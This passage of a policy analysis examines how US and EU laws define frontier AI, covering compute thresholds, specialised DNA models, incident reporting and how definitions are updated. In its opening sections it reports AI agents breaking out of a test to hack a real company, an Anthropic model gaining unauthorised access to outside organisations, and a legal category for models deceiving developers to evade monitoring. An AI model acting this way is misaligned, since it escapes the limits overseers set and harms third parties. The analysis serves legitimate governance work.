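California's definition doesn't depend on release, so both are frontier models if each took more than 10^26 operations to train. OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million. But Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the company arguably didn't have to report the break-in. SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three require actual harm, such as an injury. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomous cyberattacks, but the harm from this one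 was far below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The remaining kind of incident, which doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happen outside a test designed to bring it out. Arnold and Llerena think the break-in might meet parts of this definition. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, but it wasn't clear that the agents had tried to hide anything. Arnold and Llerena consider the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest part to show.

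Late amendments helped produce this result. The Assembly committee reports that they limited certain kinds of incident to those that result in harm. An earlier version would presumably have covered any loss of control over a frontier model, even if it hurt no one.

Arnold and Llerena note that New York and Illinois define these incidents identically, although New York's law doesn't take effect until 2027. Both models were obvious candidates for "covered frontier models" under President Trump's June order, a category defined only by hacking ability. But officials had until 1 August to set the threshold, so the category may not have existed yet.

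The EU's Act may apply differently to the two models. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI had a duty under Article 55 to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents involving it, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. It is less clear whether the Act covers the unreleased model. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. The agents' break-in at a real company may not count as such testing, because the Act defines it as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI had meant the agents to stay inside.

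Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One reason may be that this incident involved a released model. The case for a duty to report would have been much weaker if the unreleased model had acted alone. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident.

The Commission has acted despite the doubts about its powers. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent both companies requests for information after it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It also reports lawyers'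 view that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act. The requests don't settle that question, and the AI Office had no enforcement powers until August, after the break-in.

Arnold and Llerena want transparency laws to focus less on release and more on models the public can't use. Developers are likely to be the first users of their own best models, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions. Arnold and Llerena also warn that requiring a company to report only the risk assessments it chooses to make gives it a reason to make fewer. California might move toward covering models earlier. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that a proposed Assure Act would extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models.

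## Specialised models, agents and harms outside the definitions

The frontier AI laws in California and the EU base their definitions on general-purpose models and the computing used to train them. These definitions leave out specialised models, abilities that models gain after training, and most of the everyday harm that people do with AI. Legislators left most of this out on purpose, but overlooked some of it.

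### A model that writes DNA

Evo 2 is an AI model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. It learns from DNA much as a chatbot's model learns from text, by predicting what comes next. It can estimate whether a mutation is harmful and generate new sequences as long as a small bacterium's genome.

In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe a version of Evo 2 with 40.3 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. They estimate its training compute at 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and about 2% of California's. The company Basecamp Research reports 1.95 × 10^24 FLOP for the largest of its EDEN models, which also learn from DNA.

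A much bigger training run probably wouldn't bring such a model into either category. Suppose the institute trained a successor with 10^27 operations. California requires a foundation model to be "designed for generality of output", and the successor would output only DNA sequences. It would also fail the European Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models, because it wouldn't generate language, images or video. The Commission couldn't designate it as a model with systemic risk either, because only general-purpose models can legally be classed that way.

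Evo 2's tasks are all in genetics, a much narrower range than a language model's. Someone could still argue that the range is wide, because Evo 2 does many different things across all known forms of life, and Brixi and colleagues call it a "biological foundation model".

The Bletchley Declaration's non-binding clause on narrow AI might cover Evo 2. Biden's rescinded order would have covered it, because Evo 2's training compute was well above the order's threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological data.

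It is hard to tell how much danger these models add. In August 2026 a Stanford team reported using generative AI to design a synthetic virus (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). Earlier that year, researchers from several universities warned that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments. In a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% thought that AI already makes bioweapon development meaningfully more likely, or will within two to three years.

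The survey measured opinions about AI in general, so it is weak evidence of opinions about DNA models. Bettelheim and Owens also report that Anthropic disrupted five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Those were general-purpose models, which frontier laws can already cover. Anthropic said the cases were not evidence that biological threats aided by Claude were imminent. None of this evidence shows that a specialised model has helped anyone cause harm.

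There is better evidence for Evo 2 itself. Its developers excluded from the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. In their tests, the model's predictions about proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory results, and its output was effectively random when testers tried to make it generate such proteins. The developers warn that later modification might undo the precaution. The precaution was voluntary, and a less careful developer could skip it without breaking any of the frontier laws.

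### What California's legislature conceded

Governor Newsom had raised the problem of omitting specialised models when he vetoed SB 1047, so California's omission of them from SB 53 was a choice. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, in a guide to AI definitions published by Aspen Digital, call SB 53's definition narrow "on purpose". Senator Wiener, the bill's author, wanted requirements only for a small number of well-resourced companies and their most advanced models.

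SB 53's findings include a concession that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk, but it covers only foundation models, so it doesn't extend to a model like Evo 2. The Act also requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates that keep the term "frontier model" limited to "foundation models at the frontier", so these updates are unlikely to add specialised models.

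For smaller general-purpose models, the state has no reliable way to tell when that has happened. SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their smaller foundation models. But in the text that AGORA reproduces, every kind of critical safety incident involves a frontier model, so on a literal reading, no incident involving only a smaller model would qualify.

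### Ability gained after training

A finished model can do better if it uses more computing on each task. It can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which lets it notice and correct mistakes. It can also attempt a problem a hundred times and keep the best attempt. Developers can give it tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code, or run many copies as a team of agents that divide up a job and check each other's work. These methods don't change the model's parameters, so they don't add to its training compute.

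At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 10^14 operations for a 500-token answer. It uses 10^16 if it reasons for 50,000 tokens, and 10^18 if it does that a hundred times. This ten-thousandfold increase in computing does not change the model's legal position.

Brixi and colleagues used Evo 2 to design DNA that a mouse cell would pack loosely in some places and tightly in others. Evo 2 has no built-in way to control packing, so they had it write many candidate 128-letter fragments and used two other models to predict how a cell would pack each one. They kept the two best fragments and continued from there. With 30 or more candidates at each step, the designs scored around 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each doubling of the computation improved the designs by roughly the same amount. The researchers then used the method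 to write short messages in Morse code, with loosely packed stretches as the dots and dashes.

The scores are predictions by the two helper models, not laboratory measurements. Still, Evo 2 got much better at a task without further training because people used more computing power to run it, and with the helper models it could do something it could not do alone.

*Beyond Training* finds that neither the EU's threshold nor the one in Biden's order addresses computing at the time of use. Lenhart and colleagues think it is unclear whether SB 53 counts it. On a plain reading it doesn't, because the Act refers to the computing used to train a model.

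Adding this computing to the total would be a bad fix. A trillion short answers from the model in the example would come to 10^26 operations, so the total would reflect how much people use the model. Computing per task is a better measure, but it depends on the user, and the developer can't know it in advance.

This omission began largely as an oversight. Biden's drafters wrote their threshold in 2023, when training mattered most, although the British government was already pointing out that tools and scaffolds could improve a finished model. By the time California legislated in September 2025, OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, had been available for a year. The legislators counted reinforcement learning and fine-tuning but nothing further, which looks more like a choice. The EU partly addresses the omission by letting the Commission consider a model's autonomy and tools when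 deciding whether to designate it.

### The model and the system around it

Suppose a small company writes software that turns an open-weight model into an expert hacking agent. The model took 4 × 10^25 operations to train, and the company did no training itself. Under California's law, the model is not a frontier model, and neither its original developer nor the company is a frontier developer. If the model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the law would cover its original developer, but that developer might never hear of the agent.

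In the EU, both versions of the model are above the threshold, so the model's provider has duties. The company that built the agent has not modified the model, so it doesn't become the model's provider. It may have other duties under the AI Act's rules for systems, but these depend mostly on the system's purpose, not its capability.

A definition that includes systems would deal with this better. Lenhart and colleagues point out that SB 53 covers the model inside ChatGPT but perhaps not the other parts of the product, such as the software that chooses which model answers or the filters that block dangerous requests. Brundage and colleagues include systems in their definition and argue that risk comes from the interaction of software, hardware and how a company is run. Under their definition, the hacking agent could count as frontier AI in its own right if its general performance was within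 a year of the best.

But systems change all the time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, partly because of changes to the surrounding software. A legal classification could go out of date just as fast. There are also far more systems than models, and many companies that build systems know little about the models inside them.

*Beyond Training* proposes supervising the use of models directly, through twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. A provider could record how many tokens each request uses, including those used for reasoning. It could check who its customers are, limit how much they can run, require permission before an agent takes certain actions, and shut down a deployment that goes wrong. Fifteen of the twenty already have some technical basis in commercial products. Others are a long way off.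 The paper estimates that cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer is roughly five to ten years away.

The paper acknowledges that most of the mechanisms assume the company running the model cooperates, and that none is adequate against a government that runs its own model and wants to evade control. The ratings also don't cover people who run open-weight models on their own computers, where there may be no provider to keep records or refuse service. Monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does. The proposal would therefore do most for models that people rent from big companies and very little for the open-weight hacking agent.

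### Harms that don't depend on the frontier

Programs trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can reject job applicants because of their race, track people through a city by their faces, or clone a person's voice to scam their relatives. Lenhart and colleagues note that older automated systems have caused discrimination and similar harms for decades.

Some critics think the word "frontier" makes people overlook these problems, or does worse. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argues that the term "frontier AI" is itself harmful and should be rejected. *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) objects to the metaphor's history. It argues that land grabs and gold rushes in America made the idea of a frontier a "permission structure for imperialism and exploitation", and that the same could happen with AI.

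This objection has limited force against legal definitions, because the EU's articles avoid the word "frontier" and still leave out specialised models. But a name can affect which problems legislators notice, and people drafting a bill about "the frontier" are unlikely to think of a landlord's software for screening tenants. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* defends the term as useful for discussing the most advanced models of the moment, but concedes that AI governance should not be only about them.

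The main reply to the critics is that other laws deal with these harms. Maldonado cites Colorado's statute on automated decisions, California's rules on the same subject, and changes to the Illinois Human Rights Act. These apply to how people use a system, regardless of the resources used to build it. The EU's AI Act similarly regulates "high-risk" uses.

Training compute would be a very poor way to find discriminatory hiring software, which may run on a tiny model. Leaving such software out of the definitions is therefore a deliberate and sensible choice, but only where other laws cover it and are enforced. According to Lenhart and colleagues, civil rights and labour groups complained that Biden's order left surveillance and discrimination to weaker parts of its policy.

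Laws on use can also put duties on the wrong person. In an example that Lenhart and colleagues take from Boine and Rolnick (2025), a teacher uses a language model to evaluate students. Evaluating students is a high-risk use in the EU, so the teacher or the school might legally become the provider of a high-risk system, with paperwork that neither could realistically complete. The model's developer understands it much better but can't predict every use.

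California's definition of catastrophic risk includes theft by false pretense, but its other conditions exclude most fraud. If criminals used a model to cheat 100,000 people out of $20,000 each, they would be committing fraud under ordinary criminal law, and the $2 billion total would be large enough to meet California's definition. But it would be hard to call the thefts a single incident, and the theft clause doesn't apply if the criminals are supervising the model.

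The boundary is less settled in the EU. Systemic risk can include harm to fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, but only if the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Negotiators of the EU's code of practice disagreed about what that meant. According to Maldonado, the code narrowed systemic risk to four kinds: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

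### Separate triggers for separate risks

The obvious remedy is to stop using one definition for everything. Consumer Federation of America (2025) argues that "AI" covers many kinds of system, and that each needs rules matched to the harm it can do. The table shows how this might work.

| Risk | Possible trigger | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Training mainly on biological data, above a low compute threshold | Covers a lot of harmless research |
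| Cyberattacks | A score on hacking tests | Developers learn the result only after training |
| Agents acting alone | The tools and permissions a system has | Systems change constantly |
| Discrimination | Use in hiring, lending and similar decisions | Users may know little about the model |

The biological trigger is the easiest to test, because Biden's threshold of 10^23 operations is available. It would cover the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2, EDEN and ESM3, a protein model trained with 1.07 × 10^24 operations. A smaller Evo 2, with 6.5 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens, would fall below the threshold, at about 9.4 × 10^22 operations by the usual formula. Rounding its parameters up to seven billion, as its name does, would put it just over.

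Evo 2 would also fall on the same side of a compute threshold whether or not its developers had removed the dangerous viruses from its training data, and a small model trained on those viruses would fall below the threshold. A trigger based on the kind of training data would target the risk more directly, but somebody would have to list the worrying data and keep the list current.

The burden of regulating biological AI models would fall largely on scientists. *Biological AI models* (2026), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, drew on a data set of 480 such models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes how researchers used protein models during the Covid pandemic to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Heavy duties on every university laboratory with a DNA model could slow work on the next vaccine. Every extra trigger would also add another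 threshold to argue about and require regulators who understand virology as well as software.

A light duty would be easier to justify, such as requiring developers above the biological threshold to publish what data they left out and how they tested the result. Evo 2's developers did this without being required to. The duty would be more useful before release than after, since Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports more than 100,000 downloads of the models from one platform alone.

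The law doesn't have to apply all its biological safeguards to the model. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* lists screening synthetic DNA and monitoring outbreaks among the other ways to reduce the risk, and Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calls for a layered defence. A company can screen DNA orders without knowing how many operations it took to train the model a customer used.

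## How the definitions are kept up to date

A compute threshold becomes outdated in two opposite ways. Developers can afford bigger training runs every year, so more models exceed it. They also learn to get the same abilities from less compute, so capable models increasingly fall below it. Raising the threshold eases the first problem but worsens the second, and lowering it does the reverse.

### More models above the threshold

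Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, keeps a public list of models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The list runs to mid-2025 and includes 33 models, and Epoch couldn't rule out another 22. Only two have an estimate above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, a figure Epoch calls speculative. Eight others have no figure, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so more than two may have exceeded 10^26. The largest training run Epoch knows of, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26.

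Many developers don't publish enough information to calculate how much compute they used to train their models, so Epoch often estimates it from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

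*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (both 90% confidence intervals). There were 33 models above 10^25 in mid-2025, so that number would have to grow by 38% to 89% a year to fall within the forecast range.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If growth is steady between the last two dates, there will be about 120 at the end of 2028, in the upper part of Kumar and Manning's range. But the uncertainty is large, with estimates for 2027 ranging from 10 models in Epoch's conservative scenario to 80 in its aggressive one. Epoch counts each big training run once, however many versions the developer makes from it, so a regulator that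 counted every version would get a higher number.

The early part of Epoch's projection may have been too high. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests this is because the big companies were spending much of their compute on experiments to find more efficient ways to train. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model but wasn't markedly better than smaller rivals. If developers keep choosing efficiency over size, the number of models above 10^26 will grow more slowly, and more of the capable models will be below the threshold.

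### The same ability from less compute

In 2023, the British government estimated that the compute needed for a given result halves every year, a rate that may now be too slow. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running models at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. This can't replace the British figure, because it covers running models, not training them, and partly reflects cheaper chips, but it suggests that a much faster rate is worth considering.

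At the British rate, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to 2.5 × 10^25 after two years to cover the same capability. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds a year instead, the threshold would have to be 1.1 × 10^25, which is close to the EU's threshold.

Abilities spread quickly from closed models to open-weight ones, which anyone can download. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight models 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. The leading open-weight model on that measure, GLM-5.3, used security patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At the British rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about 31% in six and a half months. An ability that first took 10^26 operations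 would then take 6.9 × 10^25, and the law would not cover an open-weight model trained with that amount.

The right way to update the threshold depends on its purpose. A legislature might want it to keep covering the same level of capability, or only the biggest training runs, which Epoch AI says have grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

| Aim | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
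| Same capability, if the compute needed halves every year | 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Same capability, if it falls by two-thirds a year | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Only the biggest runs, if they grow fivefold a year | 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 |

After two years, the two aims require thresholds at least a hundred times apart. People who agree that the 10^26 threshold is outdated can therefore disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

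### Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act

Article 51(3) lets the European Commission change the EU's threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act.

Pressure to use this power has grown since 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). For example, Epoch's list puts Large 2, from the French company Mistral, at 2.1 × 10^25, and a threshold of 3 × 10^25 would free such a model from the presumption. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision.

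The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025 on a possible update to the threshold, which it preferred to keep separate from its wider simplification of digital rules. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update by April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to exceed 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute within months. The amendments of July 2026 did not change the threshold.

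Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 would leave 23 of the 25 models on Epoch's list that have an estimate below it. This would be less risky for the EU than for California, because the Commission could still designate a dangerous model below the new threshold. Raising it is also less urgent for the EU, because a provider whose model trails the leaders can try to rebut the presumption. But officials have to handle designations and rebuttals one model at a time, and a better threshold would save them much of that work.

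### California's annual review

In California, one body proposes new definitions and another decides. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It sends its report to the legislature, which can do nothing if it likes. The department has to consider five things:

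- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, aligning with any federal definition as far as the purposes of California's law allow;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover it, and preferably earlier;
- how complicated it is to work out who is covered, with a preference for simpler tests;
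- whether people other than the developer can check the answer.

Compute does better on the third and fourth criteria than on the fifth, because outsiders can't check the figure for a closed model. Anyone with access to a released model can run a benchmark on it, so a capability test could be easier to verify, even though it fails on early notice. The statute doesn't rank verification against early notice.

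The first criterion could matter most. If Congress adopted a federal definition at 10^25, the department would have to recommend a matching number unless that conflicted with the purposes of SB 53. The department must also keep the term "frontier model" limited to models at the frontier, which seems to mean raising the threshold as the biggest or best models advance. That duty gives it little reason to lower the threshold just so that the law still covers what was dangerous in 2025.

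The department took input through an online form until 1 June 2026 and told contributors it might publish their responses with their names. In August, the state's register of agency reports showed no report under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The register lists a due date every January up to 2039.

A yearly report is frequent by the standards of legislation, but open-weight models lag the frontier by only about half a year. Even if legislators adopted every recommendation at once, a new ability could emerge and reach open-weight models between one report and the next.

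### Why US agencies are slow to change a number

Congress could avoid California's problem by letting a federal agency update the definition. Agencies can act faster than legislatures and usually know more about the subject. But as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains, agencies also face several obstacles.

The first is a procedure called notice and comment. An agency generally has to publish the proposed change, let the public comment, respond to the comments and publish a final version, then wait at least 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. Getting from the proposal to the final version takes several months to several years. Economically significant rules also go through a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which typically adds several months. If the whole process took 18 months, the compute needed for a given capability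 would fall by 65% in that time at the British rate, so a threshold that was right when the agency proposed it would be nearly three times too high when it took effect.

Agencies can speed this up by skipping steps for "good cause", and in October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule against selling advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the procedure or set a deadline. President Trump's secret threshold for hacking ability presumably avoids the procedure altogether, because it is part of a voluntary programme and imposes no legal duty.

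Courts can also make it harder for agencies to update definitions. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. This makes little difference if Congress explicitly tells an agency to define a term, but it matters more if the agency's power to do so is only implied.

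If Congress had copied the May 2024 version of California's SB 1047, the law would have covered models expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. An agency might then announce each year how much compute was needed to reach that performance. Unless the statute expressly allowed these updates, a developer could sue, and the agency might lose. Even if the statute did allow them, the agency might not be allowed to replace compute with a better measure.

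A very broad permission would solve that problem but invite other legal challenges. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't hand over its power to make laws. The current test is easy to meet, since Congress need only give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935. Some justices may want a stricter test. Under the newer major questions doctrine, which the Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims power over an issue of great economic and political importance. A department that stretched an old statute on another subject to cover all frontier models would be much more vulnerable to such a challenge than one that adjusted a number because Congress had told it to.

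The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids these problems because it states the purpose of its thresholds and would expressly allow a Commerce official to raise them, but not lower them.

### The supercomputer precedent

The United States has tried to regulate computing with a fixed number before. In the 1990s and early 2000s, it restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Unlike training compute, MTOPS measures a machine's speed.

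Commercial computers soon became fast enough to count as supercomputers, so the Clinton administration had to revise the threshold repeatedly to keep the controls from hurting American manufacturers. Eventually MTOPS itself stopped being a useful measure, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

Officials kept changing the number but were much slower to replace the measure. Training compute could also become an outdated measure if developers get more and more of a model's ability from computation done when the model is used, and revising the 10^26 threshold would not fix that.

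The precedent also suggests that governments are more likely to correct a threshold that is too low than one that is too high. Computer makers had an obvious reason to ask for a higher threshold, just as France and Germany did on behalf of their AI companies. A company whose model is just below a threshold has no reason to ask for a lower one, so a threshold that is too high may go uncorrected until something bad happens.

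### A threshold that follows the largest training run

Legislators could write a definition that adjusts without an amendment. Kumar and Manning consider a threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. In their median forecast, it would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number of models above a fixed threshold each year would keep growing.

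With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25. It would cover GPT-4.5 (an estimated 6.4 × 10^25) but not Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25).

A developer would know its own compute before training, but not necessarily that of the largest run, which a competitor might be keeping secret. This problem is limited because the record can only rise, and the threshold rises with it. A planned model that is below the threshold today will still be below it when training ends, while one that is above it may fall below. An agency could remove most of the remaining doubt by publishing the threshold every January and applying it to all runs that start that year.

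The bigger problem is that one company can move the threshold for everyone. If a developer used 10^28 operations to train a single model, every model below 10^27 would immediately leave the category, even if some of them were better. The largest training run doesn't always produce the best model, as Grok 4 showed. This definition also doesn't suit anyone who wants the law to keep covering a particular dangerous ability, because models with that ability can leave the category as the threshold rises.

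### A score on a capability index

A law could instead use a score that combines many benchmarks, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which puts models on a single scale. A fixed threshold on that scale would keep covering the same level of general ability, even if developers needed far less compute to reach it.

If a law had set the line at 160 on Epoch AI's index early in 2026, the developers of three leading models could have argued for months about whether it applied. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, a score of 158.6, with an uncertainty range of 156.1 to 161.2. GPT-5.5 Pro followed in April with 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9), and Claude Fable 5 in June with 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8). Each was the highest score yet on the index, and each range included 160.

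The measure itself can also change. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that Epoch announced a new statistical method for the index on 4 November 2026. Such changes are normal in research, but if a statute relied on the latest version, a private institute could change who had legal duties by improving its statistics. If the statute froze the old version, its benchmarks would gradually become too easy to distinguish between good models. The number of models above a fixed score would also keep growing as scores rose. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174.

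Before training, a developer could only forecast a model's score. A forecast is an acceptable basis for a presumption but a poor one for a duty that begins when training starts.

### A definition kept by a federal body

Under Maldonado's proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would consult industry and keep a capability-based definition up to date. This could also prevent state definitions from diverging. California's first criterion would help, since it already moves the state towards a federal definition.

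The proposal settles who should define frontier AI but leaves the hard choices about measurement to the Center. If the Center defined frontier AI by capability alone, developers would again not know before training whether the definition covered them. The Center would do better to convert the capability into a compute figure each year and use later tests to correct the result. Congress would have to authorise both steps expressly to avoid a challenge under *Loper Bright*.

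### A definition based on unfamiliarity

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* also discusses covering the models that regulators understand least. The US Toxic Substances Control Act takes a similar approach to chemicals. A company needs permission to manufacture a "new chemical substance", meaning one that isn't on the Environmental Protection Agency's list. Chemicals on the list don't count as new, even if they are dangerous.

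An AI model would leave the frontier category once regulators understood its abilities and risks well enough. This fits the ordinary meaning of "frontier" better than any numerical threshold does, but other rules would have to cover dangers that regulators already understand.

AI models differ from chemicals in that every training run produces a new model, whereas a chemical is the same substance whoever makes it. If "new" meant "not on the list", the law would cover every model a student trained. Regulators would have to exempt whole groups, such as models expected to be no more capable than one they had already studied, and they would again face the problem of predicting capability. An exemption based on compute would let developers know in advance whether the law covered them, but it would bring back a compute threshold.

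### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure between compute and capability that shows how well a model predicts text. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. A lower perplexity means better predictions. GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's unpublished code was about 0.99, which gives a perplexity of 2.7, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. By the time the loss reached about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics.

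Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days later, supports limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits on development would be voluntary, but a statute could use the same number to define a category of models.

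Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in algorithms. If a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same loss with half the operations, a loss threshold will still cover the new model, which a compute threshold may miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment making this point from a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss also falls fairly predictably as compute grows, so a developer can forecast it before training. The developer can then measure it throughout the run and could stop before crossing the threshold.

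But figures from different companies aren't comparable, because each company measures loss on its own private code and splits text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 990. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.99 and 0.76. That difference comes entirely from how the text was split, yet it is as large as the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to the models that solved open problems. A regulator could instead measure loss per character on a shared text, but it would have to keep that text out of every developer's training data.

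Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it misses much of what makes a model capable, companies can game it, and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference comes from what OpenAI did after pre-training.

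In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much such a limit would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If leading closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov doubts can be assumed, a fixed perplexity threshold would still become outdated at about half the rate at which the field advances. It would also be easier to avoid than California's threshold in one respect, because a developer could stop pre-training just short of the limit and put the rest of its compute into reinforcement learning, which California counts towards its 10^26 operations.
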